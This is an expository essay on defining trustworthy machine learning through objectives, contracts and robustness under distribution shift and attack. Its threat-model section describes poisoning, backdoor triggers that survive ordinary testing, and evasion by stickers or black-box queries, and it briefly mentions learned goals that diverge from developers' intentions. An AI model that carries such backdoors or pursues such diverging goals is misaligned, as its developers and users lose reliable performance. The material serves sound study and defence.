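# Trustworthy machine learning as meeting objectives despite changing data and adversaries

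## What it means for a system to keep meeting its objectives

Machine learning builds software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out rules by hand. Such systems read road signs, flag hospital patients who are falling ill and detect harmful programs. Under one family of definitions, a system is trustworthy if it meets its stated objectives in use and continues to do so as the data drift, the surroundings change and adversaries interfere. An objective is a measurable statement of what the system must achieve in use. It usually comes with a performance floor, which is the lowest measured performance at which the objective still counts as met.

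*Trust in Cyberspace* (Schneider, ed., 1999), a US National Research Council study, applied this idea to networked systems such as the telephone network and the Internet before it was applied to machine learning. Such a system is trustworthy if it does what is required, and nothing else, despite environmental disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks. Learned systems add a difficulty because nobody wrote down the rule they follow, so confidence in them rests largely on results measured on particular data.

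### Training, testing and deployment

In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match a set of labelled examples, such as photographs of road signs paired with their names. In testing, the developers run the model on examples they held back and count how often it is right. In deployment, the model runs on new inputs that arrive without labels.

A test score is an estimate from a sample. If a classifier names 97% of 1,000 held-back signs correctly, chance in the choice of those signs accounts for an error of about one percentage point either way, and a larger test set would shrink that margin. But size does nothing about a second gap, the one between the kind of data in the test set and the kind the system meets in use. Any such difference between training data and data in use is a distribution shift. Theorists try to put a limit on the damage it can do.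 *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of work whose results have roughly this shape:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \text{(a measure of the shift)}$$

Here $h$ is the model, $\epsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate on the source data, from which the training and test examples come, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ is its error rate on the target data, on which it will be used. With no shift, the test result also applies to the target data. With a large shift, the inequality allows a large target error but does not imply one. If the size of the shift is unknown, the inequality gives no assurance about the target error.

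*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) describes fully representative training data as "rarely encountered in practice", so some shift is almost always present. One of its examples is a system that learns from patients at a university hospital and is then used in a veterans' hospital. According to the roadmap, learned knowledge is valid only while the regularities in the training data still hold in the world. It calls for "durable" systems that can run for long stretches without engineers rebuilding them.

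Safety engineers divide this requirement in a similar way. According to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a model is fit for purpose only if there is good reason to believe that its performance during verification represents its performance in deployment, and engineers then need further evidence that it remains fit. Even if the model and the outside world stay the same, a failure in another subsystem, such as the one that supplies the camera image, can give the model unfamiliar inputs.

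### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the correct outputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, starts from the fact that the joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

The standard types of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

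| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, the mix of inputs | $P(Y \mid X)$, the right answer for a given input | A vision model learns from daytime images and then works at night |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$, how common each answer is | $P(X \mid Y)$, what cases with that answer look like | Prevention makes an infection rarer, while infected patients show the same symptoms as before |
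| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$, the right answer for a given input | $P(X)$, the mix of inputs | A country gives an existing road sign a new meaning |

The night-time example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), and the infection example comes from *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025). The road sign example is invented.

Label shift can make a diagnostic model badly wrong even when each illness still presents as it did before. Suppose a pattern of symptoms appears in 80% of infected people and 10% of everyone else. When one person in five is infected, a patient with the pattern has a 67% chance of having the infection. If prevention reduces infections to one person in fifty, that chance falls to 14%. A model that still reports 67% will raise far too many alarms.

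*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because it changes $P(Y \mid X)$, which is what a supervised model estimates. It is also hard to notice because the inputs look the same as before, so detecting it requires newly labeled data.

Real changes often combine types, and some fit none of the types in the table. Gil and Selman describe the "open category" problem, in which a patient has a disease that was absent from a medical system's training data. If the model can only choose among the diagnoses it was trained on, it will misdiagnose that patient.

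### Poisoning, evasion and threat models

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) treats natural shift and adversarial attack as two forms of one mismatch between training data and test data. This is convenient for defining trustworthiness, but the difference between them matters more for testing because an attacker, unlike weather or disease, targets a model's weak points. A random sample of winter days gives a fair idea of winter, but a random sample of past inputs may include nothing like what an attacker will try next.

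*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard vocabulary for attacks. It first sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples or tampers with the model itself. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker leaves the model unchanged but alters an input, called an adversarial input, so that the model gets it wrong. Backdoor poisoning involves both stages. The attacker plants a pattern in some training examples and later adds it to an input to trigger the error. Ordinary test data lack the pattern, so a poisoned model can still earn an excellent test score.

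Evasion works outside the laboratory. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues also report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which attackers cropped, masked and blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

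To say that a system withstands attack therefore means little until somebody says which attacks. That is the job of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The taxonomy supplies categories for each part:

- What the attacker wants may be to disrupt the service (an availability breakdown), to extract private information (a privacy compromise), or to make the system "misperform against its intended objectives" (an integrity violation).
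- Knowledge runs from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and read the replies. Gray-box attacks lie in between.
- Among the things an attacker may be able to change are the training data, their labels, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs in use.

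A threat model for road signs might assume that the attacker wants a car's software to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, has a full copy of the classifier, and can cover up to a tenth of a sign with stickers but cannot touch the camera or the training data. Testers use demanding white-box assumptions like this one to find out how a system performs against the worst adversary, including one who knows the particular defence in place and designs an adaptive attack around it. Keeping the model secret is weak protection, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

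### The common form of the definitions

Most definitions in this family share a structure. At every time in a stated period, and for every admissible change, measured performance stays at or above the floor:

$$M(f_{t,c},\, D_{t,c}) \;\ge\; m_{\min} \qquad \text{for every } t \in [0,T] \text{ and every } c \in C$$

- $T$ is the length of the period over which the system must keep meeting its objective, and $t$ is any moment within it.
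- $C$ is the set of admissible changes: the stated shifts, conditions and attacks under which the objective must still hold. One member of $C$ is "no change".
- $f_{t,c}$ is the system as it stands at time $t$ if change $c$ has occurred. Poisoning alters this term, and so does an update by the developers.
- $D_{t,c}$ is the distribution of inputs and correct outputs at that time under that change. Distribution shift and evasion alter this term.
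- $M$ is the performance measure, for instance the share of signs that the system names correctly.
- $m_{\min}$ is the performance floor.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest match to this definition in the recent technical literature. It starts from a family of distributions, one for each admissible change, and defines robustness as bounded loss across the whole family. Loss measures error, so when it simply counts mistakes, an upper bound on loss is equivalent to a lower bound on accuracy. The definition here adds the period $T$ because a system can satisfy the inequality at launch and violate it eight months later.

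The mathematics does not determine $M$, $C$, $T$ and $m_{\min}$, so somebody has to choose them, and two careful people may choose differently. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends too much on the application. Under some definitions, the choices are an explicit commitment, or contract, to whoever relies on the system. Other definitions replace the fixed floor with a tolerance, the largest drop from a baseline that still counts as stable performance.

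### Passing on average and failing in the worst case

The most important words in the formula are "for every". For example, a hypothetical road-sign classifier must be at least 90% accurate, and its admissible changes are snow and sign alterations within the threat model above.

| Condition | Share of inputs | Accuracy | Misread signs per 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 97% | 2,700 |
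| Snow | 9% | 91% | 810 |
| Signs altered by an attacker | 1% | 60% | 400 |

The average accuracy is $0.90 \times 97 + 0.09 \times 91 + 0.01 \times 60 = 96.09$, or about 96%, which is six points above the classifier's floor. Under the common definition the classifier fails, because its accuracy on altered signs is 30 points below the floor. Accuracy on altered signs barely affects the average, which would still be 95.5% if the classifier misread every one of them.

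The average also depends on the share of inputs that are altered signs, which an attacker can change. If that share rose from 1% to 18%, the average would drop just below 90%. An attacker targeting a single junction doesn't need to lower the average, since one misread stop sign may be enough. The 60% may also overstate how well the classifier withstands attacks, because it measures performance only against the attacks that testers tried. A cleverer attack within the same threat model could push it lower.

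Worst-case requirements, however, involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as inherent. Binkyte and colleagues trace it to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training environment and raise the ordinary score but break when conditions change. Imagine a second classifier that scores 93% in clear weather, 91% in snow and 90% on altered signs. It passes under every condition, but it misreads 7,210 signs per 100,000, compared with 3,910 for the first. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a misread sign does in each case and how likely attacks are. If nobody has a reason to tamper with the signs, it may be sensible to take attacks out of $C$ and keep the first classifier.

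The verdict also depends on how finely the testers divide the conditions. The 91% for snow is an average, which could combine 95% in light snow, making up four fifths of the cases, with 75% in heavy snow. The classifier would then pass if the testers treated snow as one condition, but fail if they listed heavy snow separately.

### Lists of virtues and similar wordings

Many texts instead define trustworthy machine learning by a list of virtues. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, calls it an "umbrella term" that covers fairness, security, privacy, explainability and robustness. Such a list doesn't specify how much of each property is enough, under which conditions, or for how long. The definition by objectives specifies all of that but not which objectives a system ought to have, so a system could keep meeting an unfair one for years and still qualify. Some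 of the listed properties can also be defined in terms of change. Binkyte and colleagues restate fairness as stability when a person's protected attribute changes, and privacy as stability when one individual's record enters or leaves the training data. Explainability is harder to restate this way because it requires outputs to respond to relevant changes as well as to ignore irrelevant ones. Transparency about who built a system, and from what data, does not concern performance under change.

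Several groups separately arrived at similar definitions of trustworthiness as meeting objectives, including Schneider's committee on computer networks, safety assurance engineers and the legislators behind the European Union's AI Act. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, describes the corresponding failure in its AI agenda: a system appears aligned with its developers' intentions on familiar data, but the goals it has learned fail under distribution shift or in adversarial contexts. In *What Does It Mean for Machine Learning to Be Trustworthy?*, Papernot (2020) writes that designers of secure machine learning first need a solid understanding of what legitimate model behaviour looks like. An official catalogue provides this for road signs, but for a system that writes letters or gives advice, somebody has to decide what counts as a correct output before performance can be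 kept above a minimum standard.

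## Trustworthiness as a contract the system keeps

To check that a system keeps meeting its objectives, we first need to state those objectives as commitments. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) bases its definition of trustworthiness on this idea. It defines a model as trustworthy to a contract if the model is "capable of maintaining this contract". A contract can cover any behaviour that people might count on, such as a minimum accuracy or equal treatment of applicants of different races. On this view, a model is trustworthy only with respect to a particular contract, because it can keep one contract and break another.

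The terms of the contract can matter more than the overall score. Jacovi and Miller describe a binary classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it judges equal numbers of salaried and self-employed loan applicants, and gets 90% of the salaried ones right but only 10% of the self-employed ones. It breaks any contract that requires more than 50% accuracy overall. But it keeps a contract that requires 85% accuracy on salaried applicants, so a loan officer who knows this can use it for those applicants alone.

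Jacovi and Miller also treat the context of use as part of the contract. A classifier of medical samples may do well on those like its training data and badly on those with rare features, so a contract that leaves out the context is incomplete. The admissible changes belong in the context. The definition sets no time period, although the word "maintaining" implies one.

### From promises to contracts

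The idea comes from philosophers who wanted to explain how trusting people differs from relying on them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Katherine Hawley argued that trust depends on the other person's commitment, rejecting the view that it depends on their goodwill. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch, and you come to count on the leftovers. If she brings less one day, you go hungry, but she hasn't let you down, because she never committed to feeding you.

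*How to be trustworthy* (Hawley, 2019) argues that trustworthiness means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. People can do this by keeping their promises or by not making promises they may be unable to keep. Developers who doubt that a road-sign classifier works in snow, for example, can promise 90% accuracy in clear weather only. That promise is honest, but it gives drivers nothing to rely on when it snows.

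Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, argues against Hawley's account and suggests a way to repair it. Jacovi and Miller take the term "contractual trust" from him, meaning a belief that someone or something will stick to a specific contract. Sociologists judge a person's trustworthiness by the outcome (whether the trust was betrayed), because someone able and willing to keep a promise may still catch a cold and break it. Jacovi and Miller instead judge a model by its capability, arguing that a machine has no real intentions and its capabilities are well defined.

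The claim about capabilities is doubtful for learned systems, because developers know how a model performed on the data they tried but are unsure what it can do under other conditions. The word "capable" also doesn't specify how many failures are too many. A contract can specify this by stating a rate, such as 90 correct answers in every 100, rather than saying only that the system "reads road signs correctly".

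### Warranted and unwarranted trust

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is an attitude of the person using it. In Jacovi and Miller's account, a person trusts a model to keep a contract when she believes it can and accepts the risk that it might not. Trust therefore requires risk, but trustworthiness does not, so engineers can assess a system's trustworthiness in a laboratory where nothing is at stake.

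People can therefore trust a bad model or distrust a good one. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, lays out the combinations:

| | The system can keep the contract | The system cannot keep it |
|---|---|---|
| **The person trusts it** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| **The person distrusts it** | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

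The table is slightly too simple, because trust in a good model can also be unwarranted. For Jacovi and Miller, trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts an accurate diagnostic tool because its screens look professional. Her trust does no harm while the tool is accurate, but if an update makes it less accurate without changing the screens, she will trust it just as much. Jacovi and Miller cite a study in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

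The causal definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model worse, and measure again. If trust doesn't fall, it was not responding to the model's quality. In one design that Miller recommends, participants get to know two systems, one of which the researchers have weakened, for instance by adding random noise. Participants then choose which system to rely on for each new task without seeing the systems' answers. Miller prefers choices to questionnaires as evidence of calibrated trust because people's stated trust often doesn't match what they do.

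Jacovi and Miller want users to distrust a model for any contract it cannot keep, so that they can go on using it for what it does well. This requires finding out what the model can and cannot do. A test supports trust, they argue, only if a model that cannot keep the contract would fail it. When the evidence is a set of data, the data must be accurate and representative, the chosen measure must capture the contract, and conditions must change very little over time. Jacovi and Miller thus define trustworthiness as maintaining a contract, but the tests they describe assume there is almost no drift.

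### A score that changes over time

In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the philosopher Ferrario (2025) adds time to the definition. He asks when an AI system that has changed is still the same system, and bases his answer on the contracts the system must keep. The set of these contracts is its trustworthiness profile. A profile might require accuracy above 90%, a false positive rate of at most 7.5% across demographic groups, and 99.9% uptime over any 30 days with no interruption longer than ten minutes.

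The uptime contract allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, so a five-minute interruption does not break it. A requirement of "accuracy above 90%" is less precise because it leaves unclear whether this must hold every day or on average over a year.

Ferrario then defines a function $\tau_x(t)$, the trustworthiness level of system $x$ at time $t$, which designers compute from measurements of each capability in the profile. He illustrates it with a toy system whose only contract concerns accuracy:

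$$\tau_x(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if accuracy}(t) \ge 0.9 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.7 \le \text{accuracy}(t) < 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a company measures such a system every quarter and retrains it after the third.

| Quarter | Accuracy | Ferrario's toy score | Contract: accuracy of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 1 | Kept |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.5 | Broken |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0 | Broken |
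| 4, after retraining | 0.92 | 1 | Kept |

Under a yes-or-no contract, a narrow miss in the second quarter and a severe one in the third both count as breaches. The graded score distinguishes them, so the company can respond differently to each, for example by scheduling retraining at 0.5 and switching the system off at 0. A contract that must hold in every quarter is still broken for the year, however good the fourth quarter was.

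The score would also stay at 1 if accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.90, so a company that watched only the score would get no warning. The 0.7 cut-off is a choice, like the 0.9 floor, and a score of 0.5 does not mean "half as trustworthy" in any measurable sense. Combining several contracts into one number is harder still. If the designers average the scores, excellent uptime can offset unfair errors, and a system can look healthy overall while breaking a contract that somebody depends on.

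### Whether a retrained system has maintained anything

The original model failed to keep its contract between the first quarter and the third. If we count the engineers and their retraining schedule as part of the system, it can keep a contract that no fixed model could, much as a steel bridge stays safe because a crew repaints it. But the engineers have to retrain the model in time. If the company had retrained it when accuracy was 0.91, the larger system would have kept its contract all year. The company waited until accuracy had fallen to 0.68, so the larger system failed too.

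Ferrario regards retraining as a redesign, and as part of the nature of AI systems. His formal criterion says that a system persists between two times if it has the same function, profile and trustworthiness level at both. By that test, the system in the fourth quarter is the same one as in the first, since both score 1. But his examples suggest otherwise. In one, a software bug made a fitness app worse for some users. Engineers replaced the app's model and restored its original trustworthiness level, yet Ferrario concludes that the old system "did not persist". He compares such a repair to taking a watch apart and reassembling it, which in his view yields a different watch made from the same parts. He also mentions a continuous path between the two times, and a break in that path might explain the examples, but his formula compares only the endpoints.

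When a system changes, the people who rely on it need to know how much of the earlier evidence for trusting it still applies. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, treat a model retrained on new data as a copy whose trustworthiness has to be checked against the original. They define four grades of trustworthy copy, based on how many of the original's outputs the copy preserves and how closely.

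Two models can have nearly equal accuracy and still disagree on many cases. Suppose the company runs its first-quarter and fourth-quarter models on the same yes-or-no cases, and they score 0.93 and 0.92. If they make mostly the same mistakes, they may disagree on only 1% of cases. If they make entirely different mistakes, they disagree on 15%, and many applicants would get a different answer from the new model. A contract that specifies only accuracy doesn't distinguish between these situations. Retraining can therefore restore the average accuracy the contract requires and still disappoint people who expected consistent treatment.

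It also matters which copy of a product the contract covers. Ferrario imagines two hospitals that buy the same tool for finding small fractures in X-rays. One retrains it often on varied, carefully chosen data, and the other retrains it rarely and without proper checks. The two copies eventually differ in accuracy and reliability, so the seller's original test results no longer describe both.

### Reasonable confidence over a lifetime

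The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that runs a federally funded research centre for US space programmes, defines trusted AI as AI that can provide "reasonable confidence that it has satisfied user-defined objectives". The definition also requires the AI to satisfy those objectives properly, in an interpretable way and over its lifetime.

Confidence adds a requirement for evidence. Suppose a program steers a fleet of satellites for ten years without a mistake but leaves no usable record of its decisions. Jacovi and Miller would call it trustworthy because it has kept its contract. It does not meet the Aerospace definition, however, because its operators have little basis for confidence. Conversely, careful tests can give operators good reason to be confident in a system that fails the next day.

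Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, turns this into a formula. He describes a contract by the data the model will face, the tasks on which people will judge it, and a rule $S$ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Trustworthiness is then a probability:

$$P(S = 1 \mid B)$$

Here $B$ is the evidence about the model's behaviour. Trustworthiness in this sense depends on the assessor as well as the model, since two assessors with different evidence can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same system.

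The first quarter in the table shows why the evidence matters. If the company measured the accuracy of 0.93 on 100 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 98%, so the true accuracy could well be below the floor. With 1,000 cases, the interval runs from about 91% to 95%, and the company can be fairly sure it kept the contract. This check works when assessors can collect the kind of cases the contract covers. When they can't, as with next year's patients, Shen says they have to infer the model's behaviour from other data and tasks.

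The Aerospace definition doesn't specify how much confidence is reasonable. No one can know whether a system has met its objectives over its lifetime until that lifetime ends. During use, operators rely on evidence from live monitoring and the ability to interrupt the system when it misbehaves. If it no longer meets its requirements, they return to the start of the development cycle and update or replace it. Updates are thus an expected part of the system's life, which fits the wider system boundary that includes the engineers.

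The Aerospace framework also uses "confidence" to mean how sure the model is of each output. This confidence should match how often the model is right, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence meets this standard, but it still breaks any contract that requires 90% accuracy.

### When the contract states a bad objective

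A system can keep a contract that has the wrong terms. Suppose a bank requires that no more than 2% of the people it lends to default. A model could meet this requirement by approving only the wealthiest applicants and turning away thousands who would have repaid. Jacovi and Miller observe that the same model poses different risks to the loan officer, who fears a default, and the applicant, who fears an undeserved refusal. A contract written for the applicants might require the bank to approve at least 80% of those who would repay, and this model would break it.

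Defenders of the definition can reply that "trustworthy to this contract" is not meant as praise for the contract. Explicit wording also helps critics, who can see what the bank promised and object to it. This is a good answer to the charge that the definition is confused, but it does little for the applicants, who usually have no say in the wording. The Aerospace phrase "user-defined objectives" also leaves them out, because the bank is the user here. Jacovi and Miller allow implicit contracts, including social ones, so the applicants' expectations could count. But an implicit contract has no agreed minimum, and this one would be hard to check even if it were written down, because the bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

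### Virtues written as contracts

Another complaint is that a definition based on contracts leaves out fairness, privacy and transparency, which appear on most lists of what makes AI trustworthy. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020), for example, lists six properties of trustworthy computing, including security and usability, then adds seven for AI, including fairness and transparency, and ends with "others, yet to be identified". Jacovi and Miller reply that each item on a list can become a contract. They treat the requirements in the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI as contracts and match them to the documents and methods of analysis that could support them.

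Wing's own proposal for verifying AI systems shows what the conversion involves. She writes the task as

$$D, M \models P$$

which means that model $M$ has property $P$ under stated assumptions $D$ about the data. Naming a virtue supplies only $P$, and even that needs a precise form. The rest depends on the job. A model that looks for cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, while a model that inspects new cars at a factory must not. "Robust to dents" is therefore a sensible term in one contract and a defect in the other.

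Fairness can be written as a contract, but only by choosing a measure of it, which the word alone leaves open. Suppose two groups each contain 100 loan applicants, of whom 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. A model that predicts perfectly approves 80 people in A and 50 in B. It makes no errors in either group, so it keeps a contract for equal error rates but breaks one for equal approval rates. To approve 65 people in each group, it would have to refuse 15 people in A who would repay and approve 15 in B who would not. Jacovi and Miller accept that no single measure captures the whole social requirement of fairness and that no solution satisfies all of the measures.

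Privacy has a standard mathematical form, differential privacy, which limits how far one person's record can change the probabilities of a system's outputs. Wing suspects that transparency, by contrast, may be impossible to formalise, and concludes that we can verify only what we can formalise. Jacovi and Miller connect transparency largely with documents that developers publish about their models and data. Developers can promise to publish these, but that promise covers their own conduct rather than the model's behaviour. Shen admits that ethical principles are hard to express in computable terms but thinks people should try anyway. Until they succeed, some of the virtues cannot be part of a contract that a test could check.

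### Reliable without being trusted

A system that keeps its contracts is reliable, but some philosophers deny that reliability is enough for trust. Annette Baier used "reliance" for our attitude to objects, as when we count on a stool to hold our weight. If the stool breaks, we may be annoyed, but it has not betrayed us. Jacovi and Miller answer that mere reliance is the wrong description of people's attitude to AI, because people do attribute intentions to it and can feel betrayed by it.

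Shen disagrees. He describes an AI system as a function that turns data into other data and always gives the same output for the same input once its random inputs are fixed. He considers it a tool without moral agency and warns that treating it as a person can mislead the public. On this view, trust in the system is only a judgement about its abilities and predictability.

Shen has the better case as far as the system itself is concerned. A feeling of betrayal reflects what the user believed about the machine, and Jacovi and Miller agree that the machine has no real intentions. If Hawley is right that trust requires a commitment, that commitment most naturally comes from the developer, who can make a promise and be blamed for breaking it. Jacovi and Miller come close to this view when they say that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer. The system supplies reliable behaviour,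 and the company that promised it can be trustworthy in Hawley's sense. Someone who thinks trust requires goodwill will still not call the machine trustworthy, but could accept all the contract's terms about its performance. Likewise, an agent that pursues a different goal from the one it was given can break its contract whether or not anyone calls that a betrayal.

### Whether the contracts cover attackers

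Jacovi and Miller treat resistance to attack as one possible contract among many. They suggest that developers can build test sets for it, but they generally judge a test by whether its cases match those the system will meet later, and an attacker can study the test and choose different cases. A developer could still write a contract around a threat model, promising, for example, 90% accuracy on signs with up to a tenth of their surface covered. Wing would try to prove a similar guarantee, that a model withstands every change to an input below a set size. She would prefer proofs that also cover meaningful changes, such as rotating or darkening an image.

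Ferrario names robustness as a capability but doesn't mention attackers, and his toy function can overlook their effect. The road-sign classifier in the previous section correctly classified 96% of all signs but only 60% of altered ones. Its overall accuracy gives it a score of 1. If its profile contained a separate contract for altered signs, scored in the same bands, that contract would score 0. Measuring accuracy on altered signs would still require someone to attack the classifier deliberately.

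The Aerospace Corporation includes adversarial robustness among its attributes of trust. Its definition requires a system to produce sensible outputs when there is no attack and to detect when an attack has occurred. A system could therefore meet the definition even if it raised an alarm only after an attack had succeeded. That may be good enough for a program that sorts documents overnight, since staff can discard the bad results, but a car that has misread a stop sign needs the alarm before it reaches the junction.

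## Robustness as stability under specified changes

A contract that must hold in snow, or on signs with stickers, has to state which changes it covers and how far performance may fall. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, turn these details into a definition of robustness. The two philosophers noticed that some machine learning researchers used the word only for resistance to attack, others only for resistance to natural shifts, and some left its meaning open. They define robustness as the relative stability of a target under specific interventions on a modifier. A claim of robustness then has four parts:

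- The target is whatever should stay stable, usually the model's performance in use.
- The modifier is whatever changes, such as the distribution of inputs.
- The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that the claim covers. It corresponds to the set of admissible changes $C$.
- The tolerance is the largest change in the target that still counts as stable.

With $R$ for the target, $U$ for the modifier and $\alpha$ for the tolerance, the definition reads:

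$$d\big(R,\; R_{do(U=u)}\big) \;\le\; \alpha \qquad \text{for every } u \in C$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two states of the target. The notation $do(U=u)$ comes from research on causality and means that someone sets the modifier to $u$ and leaves everything else alone. Suppose a model does worse at hospitals with a new X-ray machine, but those hospitals also treat sicker patients. Comparing hospitals doesn't show whether the machine causes the drop in performance. Testing that would require changing the machine while keeping the patients the same.

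Every change in the domain counts equally, however rare it is. Estimates of uncertainty instead weight each scenario by its probability, so they can look reassuring when a disaster is possible but unlikely. Only drops in performance count against the tolerance here, because nobody who relies on a model would object to an improvement. Read literally, the formula would also penalise a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90%, since that is a change of ten points.

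### A natural shift and an attack in the same terms

Freiesleben and Grote's running example is a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The table lists the four parts for two claims about such a model. The limits in the table are invented.

| | Natural shift | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Accuracy in use | Accuracy in use |
| Modifier | The distribution of images, which depends on the X-ray machine | The distribution of images, which someone alters on purpose |
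| Domain | Four other machines that the hospital might buy | Any change of at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel |
| Tolerance | 3 points | 5 points |

Suppose accuracy is 94% on the original machine and 93%, 92%, 92% and 88% on the other four. The average drop of 2.75 points is within the tolerance, but the six-point drop on the last machine exceeds it, so the model is not robust. The hospital could take that machine out of the domain by not buying it, but it has no such option with the attack, whose domain also contains far more changes than anyone could test.

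Using a model can cause a shift. In a variation on the example, the model helps the hospital decide which patients to treat first, and people who distrust algorithms start going elsewhere. The mix of patients no longer matches the training data. A developer who lists only machines and lighting conditions in the domain would miss this shift.

The right tolerance depends on how much harm errors would cause. Freiesleben and Grote would permit a smaller drop in performance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

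### When stability and level disagree

A tolerance limits how far performance may fall, while a floor limits how low it may go. The two can give opposite verdicts. Suppose conditions change for two models:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop | Tolerance of 5 points | Floor of 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 10 points | Fails | Passes |
| B | 80% | 79% | 1 point | Passes | Fails |

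If trustworthiness means continuing to meet an objective, it requires a minimum level of performance. Model B never met the objective, so its stability has no value to the user. Similarly, a coin toss scores 50% on any two-class task, whatever happens to the inputs, and therefore satisfies the formula with a tolerance of zero. Freiesleben and Grote exclude such cases by requiring that a model first do well on data like its training data. If it doesn't, they write, robustness is "the least of its problems". But the formula doesn't include this requirement, and somebody still has to specify how well the model must do.

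A tolerance can guarantee a floor if the model starts high enough. With a baseline of $b$, the condition is:

$$b - \alpha \;\ge\; m_{\min}$$

Model A starts at 95%, so a tolerance of 13 points would keep it at or above 82%. No tolerance could keep model B at that level. Tolerances are also useful as warnings. Model A still passes, but it has only three points to spare, and its engineers should find out what caused the drop before conditions change again.

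Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, raise a difficulty for both approaches. A change can make the task itself harder, so that even a theoretically perfect system would do worse. They conclude that robustness is relative, with one system more or less robust than another. Such a comparison helps a buyer choose between two driving systems, but it doesn't settle whether either should drive. If the best available system stops in time in only 80% of foggy situations and the required minimum is 99%, the car should stay parked in fog.

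### Why the admissible changes need limits

No useful guarantee can cover every possible change. Take a classifier that separates stop signs from speed limit signs, and suppose that the admissible changes include an extreme concept shift: a complete reversal of the labels, so that the correct answer for every sign is now the other one. A classifier with accuracy $a$ before the reversal has accuracy $1-a$ afterwards, so it can guarantee only the smaller of the two:

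$$\min(a,\; 1-a) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the relationship between inputs and two possible labels may reverse after training, a classifier that is 95% accurate on the training distribution can guarantee only 5% accuracy. No classifier can guarantee more than 50%, which a coin toss also achieves. More training data from before the reversal would not help.

A limited reversal does much less damage. If the correct answer is swapped for at most a share $q$ of the inputs, accuracy falls by at most $q$, even if the classifier had been right about all of those inputs. With $q$ at 5%, the 95% classifier stays at or above 90%. Freiesleben and Grote argue more generally, from the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, that a model's performance always drops under some distribution, so it makes little sense to demand robustness to all of them.

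Realistic changes run into the same problem. Developers often have labelled data from one setting and only unlabelled data from the setting where the model will work. The attempt to learn from both is known as domain adaptation. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from a company mailbox and then has to sort personal mail. A well-known result for two-class tasks adds detail to the inequality in the first section:

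$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta + \lambda$$

The term $\Delta$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the models under consideration can distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one of those models achieves. Reversing every label leaves the inputs unchanged, so $\Delta$ is 0. But every model's error rates before and after the reversal add to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the inequality does not rule out any target error rate. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues survey contain some term that cannot be determined from the available data.

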